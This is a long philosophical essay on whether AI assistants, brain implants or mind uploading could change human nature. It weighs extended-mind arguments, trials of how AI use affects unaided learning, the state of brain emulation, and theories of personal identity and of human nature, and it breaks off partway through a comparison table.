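Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. At that rate, the average person in 1900 would have scored about 70 by the standards of 2000, close to the threshold for intellectual disability. James Flynn, after whom psychologists named the trend, thought that people had become used to abstract categories rather than much more intelligent. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a modern child says that both are mammals, while a child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs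 to hunt rabbits.

In some countries the trend has reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991, and found that scores rose until the cohorts of the mid-1970s and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so a change in which families had children can't explain it. These results are good evidence that people's surroundings affect how they think, but a gain that can reverse within a generation is a poor precedent for ever-faster enhancement.

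In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture builds some of the mechanisms people think with, as well as giving them things to think about. These mechanisms include imitation and the ability to work out what other people believe. On her view, children acquire them much as they learn to read, by applying general learning abilities to what other people show them.

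Some evidence for this comes from Nicaragua, where deaf people began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s. The first signers had few signs for mental states. As adults, many failed tests of whether they understood that someone else could hold a false belief, and they improved after learning more of these signs. But the study was very small, and the signs may only have helped people use an ability they already had. Heyes's thesis is disputed, especially for language, which most researchers think depends on specific genetic preparation. Reading is a much less disputed example of a mental mechanism that people learn.

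### Otto's notebook

In 1998, Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark made the stronger claim that a tool can be part of its user's mind. They listed themselves as authors in order of how strongly they believed it, with Clark first.

Clark and Chalmers's main example involves two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he always carries. He looks up the address and goes. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

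This reasoning relies on the parity principle, which holds that if we would readily call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. A tool such as Otto's notebook qualifies only if it is reliably available and easy to consult, and if its user trusts its contents without checking.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reply with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that something can support thinking without being part of it. Nobody could think for long without lungs, for example, but lungs are not part of the mind.

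Clark answered in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that what matters is whether a part belongs to a larger system that thinks. This is a fair answer to the joke, but it leaves open which larger systems count. Adams and Aizawa think a notebook lacks the kind of processing found in brains, while Clark and Chalmers care only about the role it plays. I doubt any experiment could settle this, since both sides agree on everything Otto does.

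The three conditions are more useful for judging AI assistants. An assistant on a phone is nearly always available and easy to consult. It also meets the condition of trust if the user accepts everything it produces, as Otto does with his notebook, but not if the user checks everything. The assistant therefore has the best claim to be part of a person's mind when that person uses it least critically.

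Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a language model could itself be like Otto. They connected one to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and called the result Digital Andy. When a user asks a question, a separate program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model. Without the database, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. But when they told it to impersonate Clark, it could identify Otto without the database, so the model already contained some of the information.

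They concluded that Digital Andy was not an extended system, partly because the model does not decide when to search, whereas Otto decides when to open his notebook. Like Otto, a person who asks an assistant a question decides when to use it, but someone whose software suggests the next sentence before they have thought of one is closer to Digital Andy.

Otto's notebook held things he had already learned, but an assistant can produce an argument that its user has never considered and may not understand. This makes it more like a colleague, and we don't usually say that someone who asks a clever colleague for help has become cleverer. Clark is optimistic, however, and Downes, a Canadian writer on education, quotes him predicting that people will "routinely extend" their minds with "more personalized A.I.", provided it is properly integrated with what the brain knows.

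Altman has described an even looser connection. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that he suggested a merger might start with people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". If that is enough, the third premise is easy to satisfy, but it then implies little about anyone's cognition.

### Performance with AI and ability without it

Whatever we decide about Otto, researchers can measure how well people do with an assistant and how well they do once it is gone. A person can improve on the first measure while getting worse on the second.

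The best-known study, from the MIT Media Lab in 2025, does not separate the two very well. According to the summary in *PAUSE (2026)*, 54 people wrote essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. But people who do less of the writing can be expected to show less of the brain activity that goes with it. The more interesting claim is that the effect lingered when ChatGPT users wrote without help in a last session, but only 18 people took part in it, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development (2026)*. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) argues for a more conservative interpretation, which seems right with so few people.

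Larger trials have tested people's unaided ability directly. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at a large high school in Turkey. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints and withheld answers, and some with neither. All then took a test without AI.

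*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 adults. In the second, people worked through fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

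In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. All the students took a test without AI immediately afterwards, and a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game with 64 discs. Some had AI at first and others didn't, and then everyone played without it.

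| Study | Result while AI was available | Result afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | 48% more practice problems solved | Test scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | 127% more practice problems solved | No difference |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | More problems solved | 71% of problems solved, against 77% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essays 0.34 standard deviations better | Scores 7.2 points higher at once and 3.9 points higher a week later |
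| *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* | 27.3 discs, against 21.5 | No reliable difference |

People performed better in every row while they had AI, but the size of the improvement barely predicts how well they could do alone. The Turkish students with the hint-giving tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group but learned no more. In the disc game, the people who did best with AI tended to do worse without it.

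The harm in Liu and colleagues' experiments is smaller than it first appears. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. But Liu and colleagues had dropped participants who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid being dropped by copying its answers. The second experiment instead screened participants with a test before they had access to AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. AI users were also more likely to skip problems in the first experiment, but the difference in the second was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody earned more for correct answers, so participants lost no money by skipping problems.

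The positive result from Contractor and Reyes needs similar care, because some students with AI broke the rules on the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it roughly halves the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but by then the gain was only just distinguishable from chance. The result does fit with other research. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 earlier trials and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 up seven or eight places. In one of those trials, held in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone, a guided version of Google's Gemini raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. In another, 572 students in Nottingham learned Esperanto no better with ChatGPT than without it.

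### Why the trials disagree

Results varied with what people asked the AI to do. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The undergraduates who had AI write for them produced by far the best essays in the first session, 1.5 standard deviations above the control group, but their advantage was gone a week later. They made up only 9% of the AI users, or about six students. In both studies people chose how to use the AI, and less motivated people may be more likely to ask for answers.

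Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, encouraging people to use AI for explanations or hints raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and the AI users spent more of it reading and less writing. Outside a laboratory, many students will instead use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning (2026)* analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the mathematics problems that it could do for them, and they knew less afterwards. The study reflects ordinary studying better than a supervised experiment does, though it was not a randomised trial. Both findings can be true if AI helps people learn more per hour but leads them to study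 for fewer hours.

People can also lose skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification (2026)* cites a study of colonoscopies at several hospitals. Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. After they began using AI in some examinations, they found adenomas in only 22.4% of those they did without it. This drop of a fifth is worrying, but the study can't prove that the doctors' skills declined, because the patients may have changed between the two periods.

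People are bad at judging these effects. The undergraduates who had studied without AI guessed that using it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured gain. In the disc game, people who had used AI rated their later unaided play more highly than the control group rated its own, though they played no better. Users' reports that AI has made them cleverer are therefore weak evidence for the third premise.

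The models in these trials are already old. Today's assistants probably explain things better, which should help people who want to learn, but they can also do much more of the work for people who don't.

### What each child starts with

Far more people use AI assistants than have ever had brain implants. Contractor and Reyes cite a figure of more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022, while perhaps a few hundred people have ever had a brain–computer interface. Literacy took thousands of years to reach most of humanity, so in that sense AI has sped up the old process of changing cognition from outside the brain.

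AI assistants have spread so fast partly because they are easy to use. Anyone who can type a question can use one within minutes. A child needs years of practice to read fluently, and that practice changes the brain. Because assistants take so little practice, using them may change the brain very little.

Learning to read is also harder to undo than using an AI assistant. A fluent reader cannot choose not to read a familiar word they are looking at, but someone who loses access to an assistant immediately loses most of the benefit, as the people in the fraction experiment did. A society might find it harder than an individual to do without assistants, especially if its doctors and programmers had stopped practising the skills they would need.

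Neither change passes to children at birth. The ten six-year-olds had to build a word area from scratch, as all children do, however well their parents read. The gains accumulate outside the brain, in books, schools and now AI models. Each generation therefore has better tools than the last but is born with much the same brain. This may still be enough to transform how people live, but it is not the merger Kurzweil describes, in which a person's own capacity to think grows along with the machines. Whether a learned change could alter human nature is a separate question.

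A chess player using a computer can play far better than her own skill would allow. In the mid-2000s, people working with computers could beat the best computers playing alone. Programs have since become so strong that human advice rarely improves their moves. A player with a phone can now produce better chess than any of those teams did, but she may not understand the moves, and without the phone she would play about as well as she did before.

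## Uploading and the survival of the person

Someone with an implant or an AI assistant still thinks with a biological brain and is limited by it. Uploading would remove those limits by moving the whole mind to a computer, where engineers could speed it up or enlarge it. That would completely satisfy Kurzweil's third premise, but only if the mind in the computer still belonged to the person who chose to be uploaded.

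*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two main routes to uploading. In one, scan-and-copy, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin layers, record every neuron and connection, and load the result into a computer model. Every existing scanning method that shows enough detail destroys the brain, although a harmless scan may be possible in principle.

In gradual replacement, tiny robots enter a living brain. Each one attaches to a neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes over its work, until no biological neurons are left. One of Chalmers's examples takes 100 months, which would require the robots to replace about 330 neurons every second (86 billion neurons in 263 million seconds). Nobody has built such robots, so nearly all the scientific progress has been towards scan-and-copy.

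### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating one. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked it about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the holiday or say that it had no memory of it.

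Emulating a brain requires a complete map of its wiring (a connectome). It also requires knowing how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strong each synapse (the junction between two neurons) is, and how synapses change with experience. Electron microscopes show the shape of the wiring but very little of the chemistry behind these properties. Researchers therefore need to record neural activity in a living animal and then map the same animal's brain after it dies.

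They also need a way to tell whether they have succeeded, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no agreed test. Matching the recorded activity is not enough, because models with different settings can produce similar activity. Testing a human upload would be harder still. If the scan destroyed the brain, nobody could ask the original and the copy the same new question and compare their answers.

### Worms, flies and mice

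| Brain | Neurons | Largest detailed wiring map | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete | Crawl towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 | Complete | Predict some responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | Reproduce activity in part of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Run the right number of neurons with guessed wiring |

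Biologists published the roundworm's wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Forty years later, no computer model does everything the worm does. One of the best, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and 96 muscles and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm following a chemical trail, but it cannot learn as real worms do.

The worm also shows why a wiring map isn't enough. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often differed from those expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their synapses. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ from one worm to another, so a model that averages many worms is not a copy of any of them.

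In 2024 researchers completed the wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Another team turned the map into a working model with highly simplified neurons. When they fed a sugar signal into the model's taste neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. But most of the model's other neurons stayed silent.

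In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest achievement. Every 15 milliseconds, the software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to move like a fly, then convert these instructions into leg movements. The team chose the links between brain and body by hand, and the model largely leaves out learning, hormones and hunger.

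Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. The script would only need to make the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward. This is a decisive objection to treating the video as evidence of an upload, even if the brain model is sound. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, who had told the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence".

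In September 2026 another group published a single map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls the largest brain map to date. It covers 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The nerve cord, which Eon's model left out, controls the detailed movements of the legs. If researchers can work out how the mapped neurons behave, a future virtual fly could walk using a modelled nervous system instead of a ready-made controller.

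Mammals are much harder. In 2025 a consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse while it was alive. Nobody can make such recordings across a whole mouse brain, because light scatters in the tissue and microscopes can't see individual cells deeper than a millimetre or two.

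### The human brain

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. The largest human sample mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre of tissue from an epilepsy patient's brain. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, but the first release included only 104 that people had fully checked, which took more than three and a half hours per cell. Images of a whole human brain at the finest resolution would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

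Computing power is less of an obstacle. Researchers at Fudan University have already simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so its roughly five minutes of brain time would have taken about ten hours. It isn't a copy of anyone's brain, because the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

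A 2026 expert review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering* also concludes that measurement is the main limit. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* reports that the fidelity of a "digital twin" depends on how much of an individual's living brain scientists can observe and how up to date they can keep those observations. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* described a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data. If the model only learned to predict those data, it would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

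Schons, who led the 2025 survey, thinks a convincing emulation of a mouse brain might arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human emulation could easily arrive 20 to 50 years later than that. Even his optimistic date is slightly later than Kurzweil's 2045.

Superintelligent machines could bring whole brain emulation sooner, but they would still have to preserve, slice and image the tissue. The forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and that going from AGI to a first emulation would take at least a year or so. If these rough estimates for untried methods are right, and superintelligence arrives in the 2030s as Kurzweil expects, human emulation by 2045 is possible.

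Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Nobody would survive in such an emulation, whichever theory of survival is right. Preserving a particular person would require reproducing that person's own wiring and the rules by which their synapses change. Most existing models keep the synapses fixed. A human upload built that way might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it would form no lasting memories. The forum essay suggests that if the rules were slightly wrong, the upload might drift away from the original's personality, like someone on a long course of a mind-altering drug.

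### Whether an upload would be conscious

Solving all these engineering problems would still leave open whether the person survives. Chalmers divides this into two questions: whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. An upload without consciousness might act exactly like the original, but it would have no experiences, so there would be little point in surviving that way.

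Chalmers favours functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. His opponents think only living things can be conscious. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either.

In his main argument, artificial neurons gradually replace a person's biological ones. Each responds to every input exactly as the original did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the finished upload is not conscious, consciousness must have vanished either suddenly or gradually along the way.

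If consciousness vanished suddenly while neurons were being replaced one at a time, a single replacement made the difference. Engineers could divide that replacement into ten smaller steps and ask again whether consciousness faded or vanished suddenly. If they kept dividing, they would eventually find either that it faded over several steps or that replacing one tiny part of one neuron had switched it off. Chalmers thinks the second outcome is extremely unlikely.

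If consciousness faded, at some stage the person would see a sunset in black and white but still praise its reds and insist that nothing had changed. They would be conscious, with every part of the brain doing its usual job, yet badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too. He concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout, and that a full upload would also be conscious.

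People can be badly wrong about their experience. Some patients blinded by a stroke insist that they can see. But brain damage explains their mistake, and the partly replaced brain has no such damage. The argument's real weakness is that the replacement parts guarantee the same behaviour. The person would praise the sunset whether or not the colours had faded, so the praise is no evidence that the colours are still there. Chalmers also predicts that people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives are partly uploaded. He is probably right, but their confidence would rest on behaviour that was bound to stay the same.

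Pigliucci (2014), in *Mind uploading*, replies to Chalmers. In a passage quoted by the IEET, he draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's distinction between specialised "modular" mental processes and "global" ones. On Pigliucci's reading, only the modular processes are computational, and consciousness is global. If so, a theory that treats the mind as a computer program leaves out consciousness.

Pigliucci raises a serious objection to the idea that thinking is computation, but an emulation needs only a computer that can calculate what neurons do. Computers simulate storms, even though storms aren't computations. Pigliucci would need to show that the behaviour of neurons cannot be computed. Chalmers accepts that his own argument would fail if it can't be, because perfect artificial parts would be impossible.

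An opponent can still object that a simulated brain need not be conscious, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Chalmers agrees about the storm, but replies that a simulated computer really is a computer. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing, and Chalmers chooses computing because of his fading qualia argument.

Wang, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, argues that consciousness depends on dissipative processes (ones that continually use up energy) in one particular physical system, so copying a brain's organisation cannot transfer its consciousness. In his view, the survival of an unconscious upload would be worthless, and a conscious upload would have its own consciousness rather than that of the person who was copied.

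Computers use up energy too, so Wang's argument depends on the claim that consciousness belongs to one particular system. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the body constantly replaces its own matter. Wang could answer that the living process continues while the matter changes. He would then have to explain why replacing a neuron with an artificial one that does the same job in that process would interrupt it.

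### Whether it would be the same person

Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the person who was uploaded. If Dave had a perfect physical duplicate, the two would have the same kind of thoughts and feelings. If someone then killed Dave, he might take some comfort in knowing that the duplicate would survive, but he would still die. So two beings can have the same organisation without being the same person.

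Chalmers considers three kinds of theory about what else a person's survival requires. Biological theorists think a brain or a living organism must survive. Psychological theorists think memories and other mental states must continue in the right way. Closest-continuer theorists think a person survives as the later being most closely related to them, as long as the relation is close enough.

| Theory | Copying that destroys the brain | Copying that leaves the brain alive | Gradual replacement |
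|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dave dies | Dave survives in his body | Dave probably dies along the way |
| Psychological | Dave survives, if the upload is conscious | Two beings have a claim to be Dave | Dave survives |
| Closest continuer | Dave survives as the upload | Dave survives in his body | Dave survives |

Copying that leaves the original alive is the hardest case for anyone who hopes to survive by being copied. Chalmers imagines Dave being copied this way, and calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. BioDave wakes up in the clinic with Dave's body and will expect to keep Dave's house and friends. DigiDave also remembers buying the house, but most people would call him a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

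A closest-continuer theorist can answer that destroying Dave's brain makes the upload Dave, because it removes the better candidate. Dave's survival then depends on something that happens outside the computer. He wakes up in the machine if the technicians destroy his brain as planned, but the same program is someone else if their equipment jams and the brain survives. Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptable.

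The neuroscientist Michael Graziano describes an upload as "a new and equally valid version" of the person, in a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019). This gives equal standing to the biological person and the upload, but they cannot both be identical to the person who existed before the upload. If they were, they would also be identical to each other, and they are already having different experiences.

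The British philosopher Derek Parfit offered a solution in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He considered a case in which a person's brain is divided and each half works well in a new body. If only one half had survived, we would say that the person had lived. It would be odd to say that the person had died because the other half survived too. Parfit concluded that the person is identical to neither of the two resulting people but is related to both in the way that matters. He argued that people should care about this relation, which consists of psychological connections, rather than about identity.

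On this view, Dave could have what matters in survival through both BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers regards this as the best reply for someone who thinks copying preserves people. But it doesn't settle which of them owns Dave's property, and it may be little comfort to BioDave, who hoped to escape his ageing body but wakes up still in it.

Gradual replacement supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. It's hard to believe that any single operation turns him into someone else, and if none of them does, he is still Dave after the hundredth. If survival instead comes in degrees and Dave slowly fades away, as an opponent can say, then the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might be slowly killing everyone. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, especially if they stayed conscious throughout.

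Chalmers then imagines speeding up the replacement. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds, and it's not obvious why an instant replacement should be different. But an instant replacement is destructive copying. The best response is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one seems to remain the same ship, while a replica built from scratch seems to be a new one. Chalmers leans towards thinking people would survive destructive copying, but he would hesitate to try it himself.

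Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers on whether a traveller survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 31% towards death. Even among those who favoured psychological theories, 22% answered that the traveller dies. Uploading should be harder to accept than teletransportation, because it also changes the kind of material.

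### Transformed, added to or replaced

Uploading would transform humanity only if people survive as their uploads. Suppose a million people upload themselves. If they survive this way, their own minds have moved into machines, as Kurzweil's third premise requires. If uploading only makes copies and leaves the originals alive, humanity has gained a million new minds, but the original people have the same minds as before. If it makes copies and destroys the originals, a million people have died and copies have replaced them.

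No experiment could show whether a million uploaded people had survived or had died and been replaced by perfect copies. In either case, the uploads would remember their childhoods and report that the procedure had worked. Parfit might say that the difference between being transformed and being replaced matters less than it seems, as long as memories, intentions and character carry over. That is a reasonable view of what is worth preserving, but a person would have to be very sure of it before letting technicians slice up their brain.

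Kurzweil's merger has an advantage here, because it would add artificial neurons to a living brain instead of copying it. Chalmers thinks people could probably survive even a complete redesign of their minds if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. If he is right, Schneider's worry about becoming someone else would apply mainly to changes that were too fast or too drastic. But gradual change depends on nanobots that nobody has built, while the scanning methods that are improving destroy the brain.

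Chalmers considers reconstructing people from brain scans, recordings, writings and other people's accounts of them. He jokes that he writes about uploading partly so that a future superintelligence will reconstruct him, if only to prove him wrong. A superintelligence might produce a convincing version of Chalmers from his papers and lectures, but it would have to invent most of what he never wrote down or told anyone.

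Whatever the method, the first uploads would be rare. Running one human emulation in real time would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the forum essay's central estimate. The essay puts the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 at the equivalent of 40 million H100s, enough for 2,000 people if nobody used it for anything else. Running everyone alive would take about 4 million times as much computing power, or 22 more doublings.

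## What would count as a change in human nature

Even if uploading, implants or AI assistants satisfied Kurzweil's third premise, his argument would still need the fourth, that the result changes human nature. Whether it does depends on what human nature is, and some philosophers deny that it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* attributes part of the difficulty to Aristotle and his medieval readers, who passed on several ideas under one name. Human nature can mean whatever in people does not result from deliberate human action. It can also mean the inner blueprint they develop from, the mature form they develop into, the form they ought to reach, or the properties that make something human. By the first definition, an implant could never become part of human nature, even if everyone had one.

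### A fixed essence

A human essence is a set of properties that every human must have and that nothing else has in full. The usual comparison is with gold, because every gold atom has 79 protons, no other atom does, and this helps explain why gold is yellow. According to *A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery, 2008), philosophers have proposed reason, morality, humour and the knowledge of death as essential to humans. Descartes chose language, arguing in 1637 that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Language models now do this, so Descartes was wrong about what only humans can do, but no human changed when the models started doing it.

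The philosopher David Hull raised a more general objection in *On Human Nature* (1986). Species evolve because their members vary, so it is very unlikely that any set of traits belongs to every human and always will. Any traits that all humans do share today are largely an evolutionary accident. People born without legs, or unable to learn a language, are still human. In *Recent Work on Human Nature*, Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer (2014) add that no gene is both shared by all members of a species and unique to that species.

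On this view, people are human because of their descent. The philosopher Grant Ramsey, in *Human Nature*, imagines a tree with branches grafted from several kinds of fruit tree. A small round fruit on the pear branch is still a pear, though a strange one, and an apple that tastes like a pear is still an apple.

Hull concluded that there is no such thing as human nature. Ramsey accepts that species have no essences but denies that a nature has to be an essence. Someone who says that lions are aggressive by nature means that lions tend to be aggressive, and a gentle lion is still a lion. This is a good answer because it accepts Hull's decisive argument against essences but leaves room for the generalisations that psychologists and anthropologists still make about people. Kronfeldner and colleagues reasonably want a concept of human nature that makes sense of those generalisations.

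### Traits that most people owe to evolution

Machery defines human nature as the properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. A property counts only if most humans share it and social learning alone doesn't explain it. Walking on two legs and fearing unexpected noises both qualify.

On Machery's account, the belief that water is wet does not count as part of human nature, because people learn it from experience. Machery concedes that evolution contributes even to this belief, by giving people a sense of touch. But the belief did not develop from an older trait, whereas human shame probably developed from an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and the great apes. On this account, human nature can change, and there is nothing wrong with a person who lacks part of it.

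In the earlier paper *Human Nature in a Post-Essentialist World*, Ramsey objected that Machery's definition would exclude menopause and breastfeeding from human nature, because only women experience them. He also doubted that anyone can sort traits into evolved and learned ones. Machery can answer this for speech, which counts because learning is only part of its explanation, but other cases are harder. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who thinks children learn some of the mechanisms they think with, has a similar definition, but hers includes some of these learned mechanisms. The difference matters for AI because an assistant could teach a child new ways of thinking but could not change the child's evolutionary history.

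### Patterns across human lives

Ramsey himself takes human nature to be the way traits cluster across all the lives that people now alive could lead, meaning the whole pattern of links between earlier and later traits. The same person might grow rich and have a large family, or die of a disease in childhood. Across these possible lives, people who grow up hearing English nearly always learn to speak it, and women who breastfeed have nearly always given birth. This account does not divide traits into natural and unnatural ones.

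Ramsey describes each link with two numbers. Pervasiveness, p, is the share of lives that contain the earlier trait. Robustness, r, is the share of those lives that also contain the later one. If 1% of people had a memory implant and 95% of those with one could recite a book after one reading, p would be 0.01 and r would be 0.95. Making the earlier trait more specific usually raises r and lowers p. For example, heavy drinkers who also smoke are rarer than drinkers in general but more likely to get cancer of the oesophagus.

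Ramsey admits that his account is extremely permissive. "Every human that has mass will die" scores the maximum on both numbers but is useless. A bigger difficulty for the Singularity is deciding which lives count as possible. If lives in any imaginable environment count, people today already have the potential to recite books with an implant, so fitting one would not change their nature. If the only possible lives are those that present surroundings allow, almost any new technology changes human nature. Ramsey starts from a person with particular genes in a particular environment, which favours the narrower reading.

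### A standard of flourishing

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson thought that human nature sets a standard that people can meet or fall short of. "The tiger has four legs" is true even though some tigers have three, and it implies that a three-legged tiger has a defect. The statement would still be true if most tigers lost a leg to traps, because it is not about averages. Foot held that moral judgments about people work the same way, so a cruel person falls short as a human being much as a three-legged tiger falls short as a tiger.

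Evolutionary biology has no place for such a standard, because it treats variation as the raw material of evolution and does not regard any one form as correct. The British philosopher Tim Lewens therefore objects that Foot and Thompson have shown only that people tend to think this way, not that they are right to. *Is There a Role for 'Human Nature' in Debates About Human Enhancement?* (2015) defends them with Thompson's example of someone who meets an unfamiliar jellyfish. To suppose that its tentacles are not parasites or tumours, the observer already needs some idea of how this kind of creature lives. On this argument, biologists cannot identify what they are studying without the idea that Lewens rejects.

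This may well be right about jellyfish, but knowing what tentacles are for does not explain why a jellyfish ought to have them, and it helps even less in deciding how people ought to live.

Martha Nussbaum avoids the conflict with biology by starting from ethics. She asks which abilities people in many cultures would, on reflection, consider necessary for a fully human life. Her list includes health, play, relationships with others and practical reason (the ability to plan one's own life). Critics have objected that such a list denies groups such as deaf communities the right to set their own standards. Nussbaum also decides what belongs to human nature by asking what is valuable, so it is unclear what the term "human nature" adds.

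### Reliable dispositions

In 2012 Lewens argued that biology supports only a very permissive idea of human nature. It covers whatever the species as a whole is reliably disposed to do, whether the behaviour is learned or inherited, good or bad. Lewens accepts that such a broad idea can't help anyone decide which changes to welcome, and thinks people should stop mentioning human nature when they argue about enhancement, because the phrase leads them to imagine a standard like Foot's.

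Ramsey (2012), in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement*, shares Lewens's doubts about Machery but disagrees with this advice. His later paper suggests why. If adults who were abused as children tend to be aggressive towards their own children, that is a fact about human nature in Ramsey's sense, and people can use it to decide where to intervene, though they could do so without calling it human nature.

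### Four test cases

The table compares the accounts by applying them to four imagined futures. None of these philosophers considered exactly these cases, so the verdicts are drawn from their definitions. The gene edits in the last column greatly improve memory.

| Account | Superintelligent AI exists, people unmodified | Every child grows up with an AI assistant | 1% of adults have memory implants | Every newborn has edited genes |
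|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed essence | No change | No change | No change | No change, unless the children are not human |
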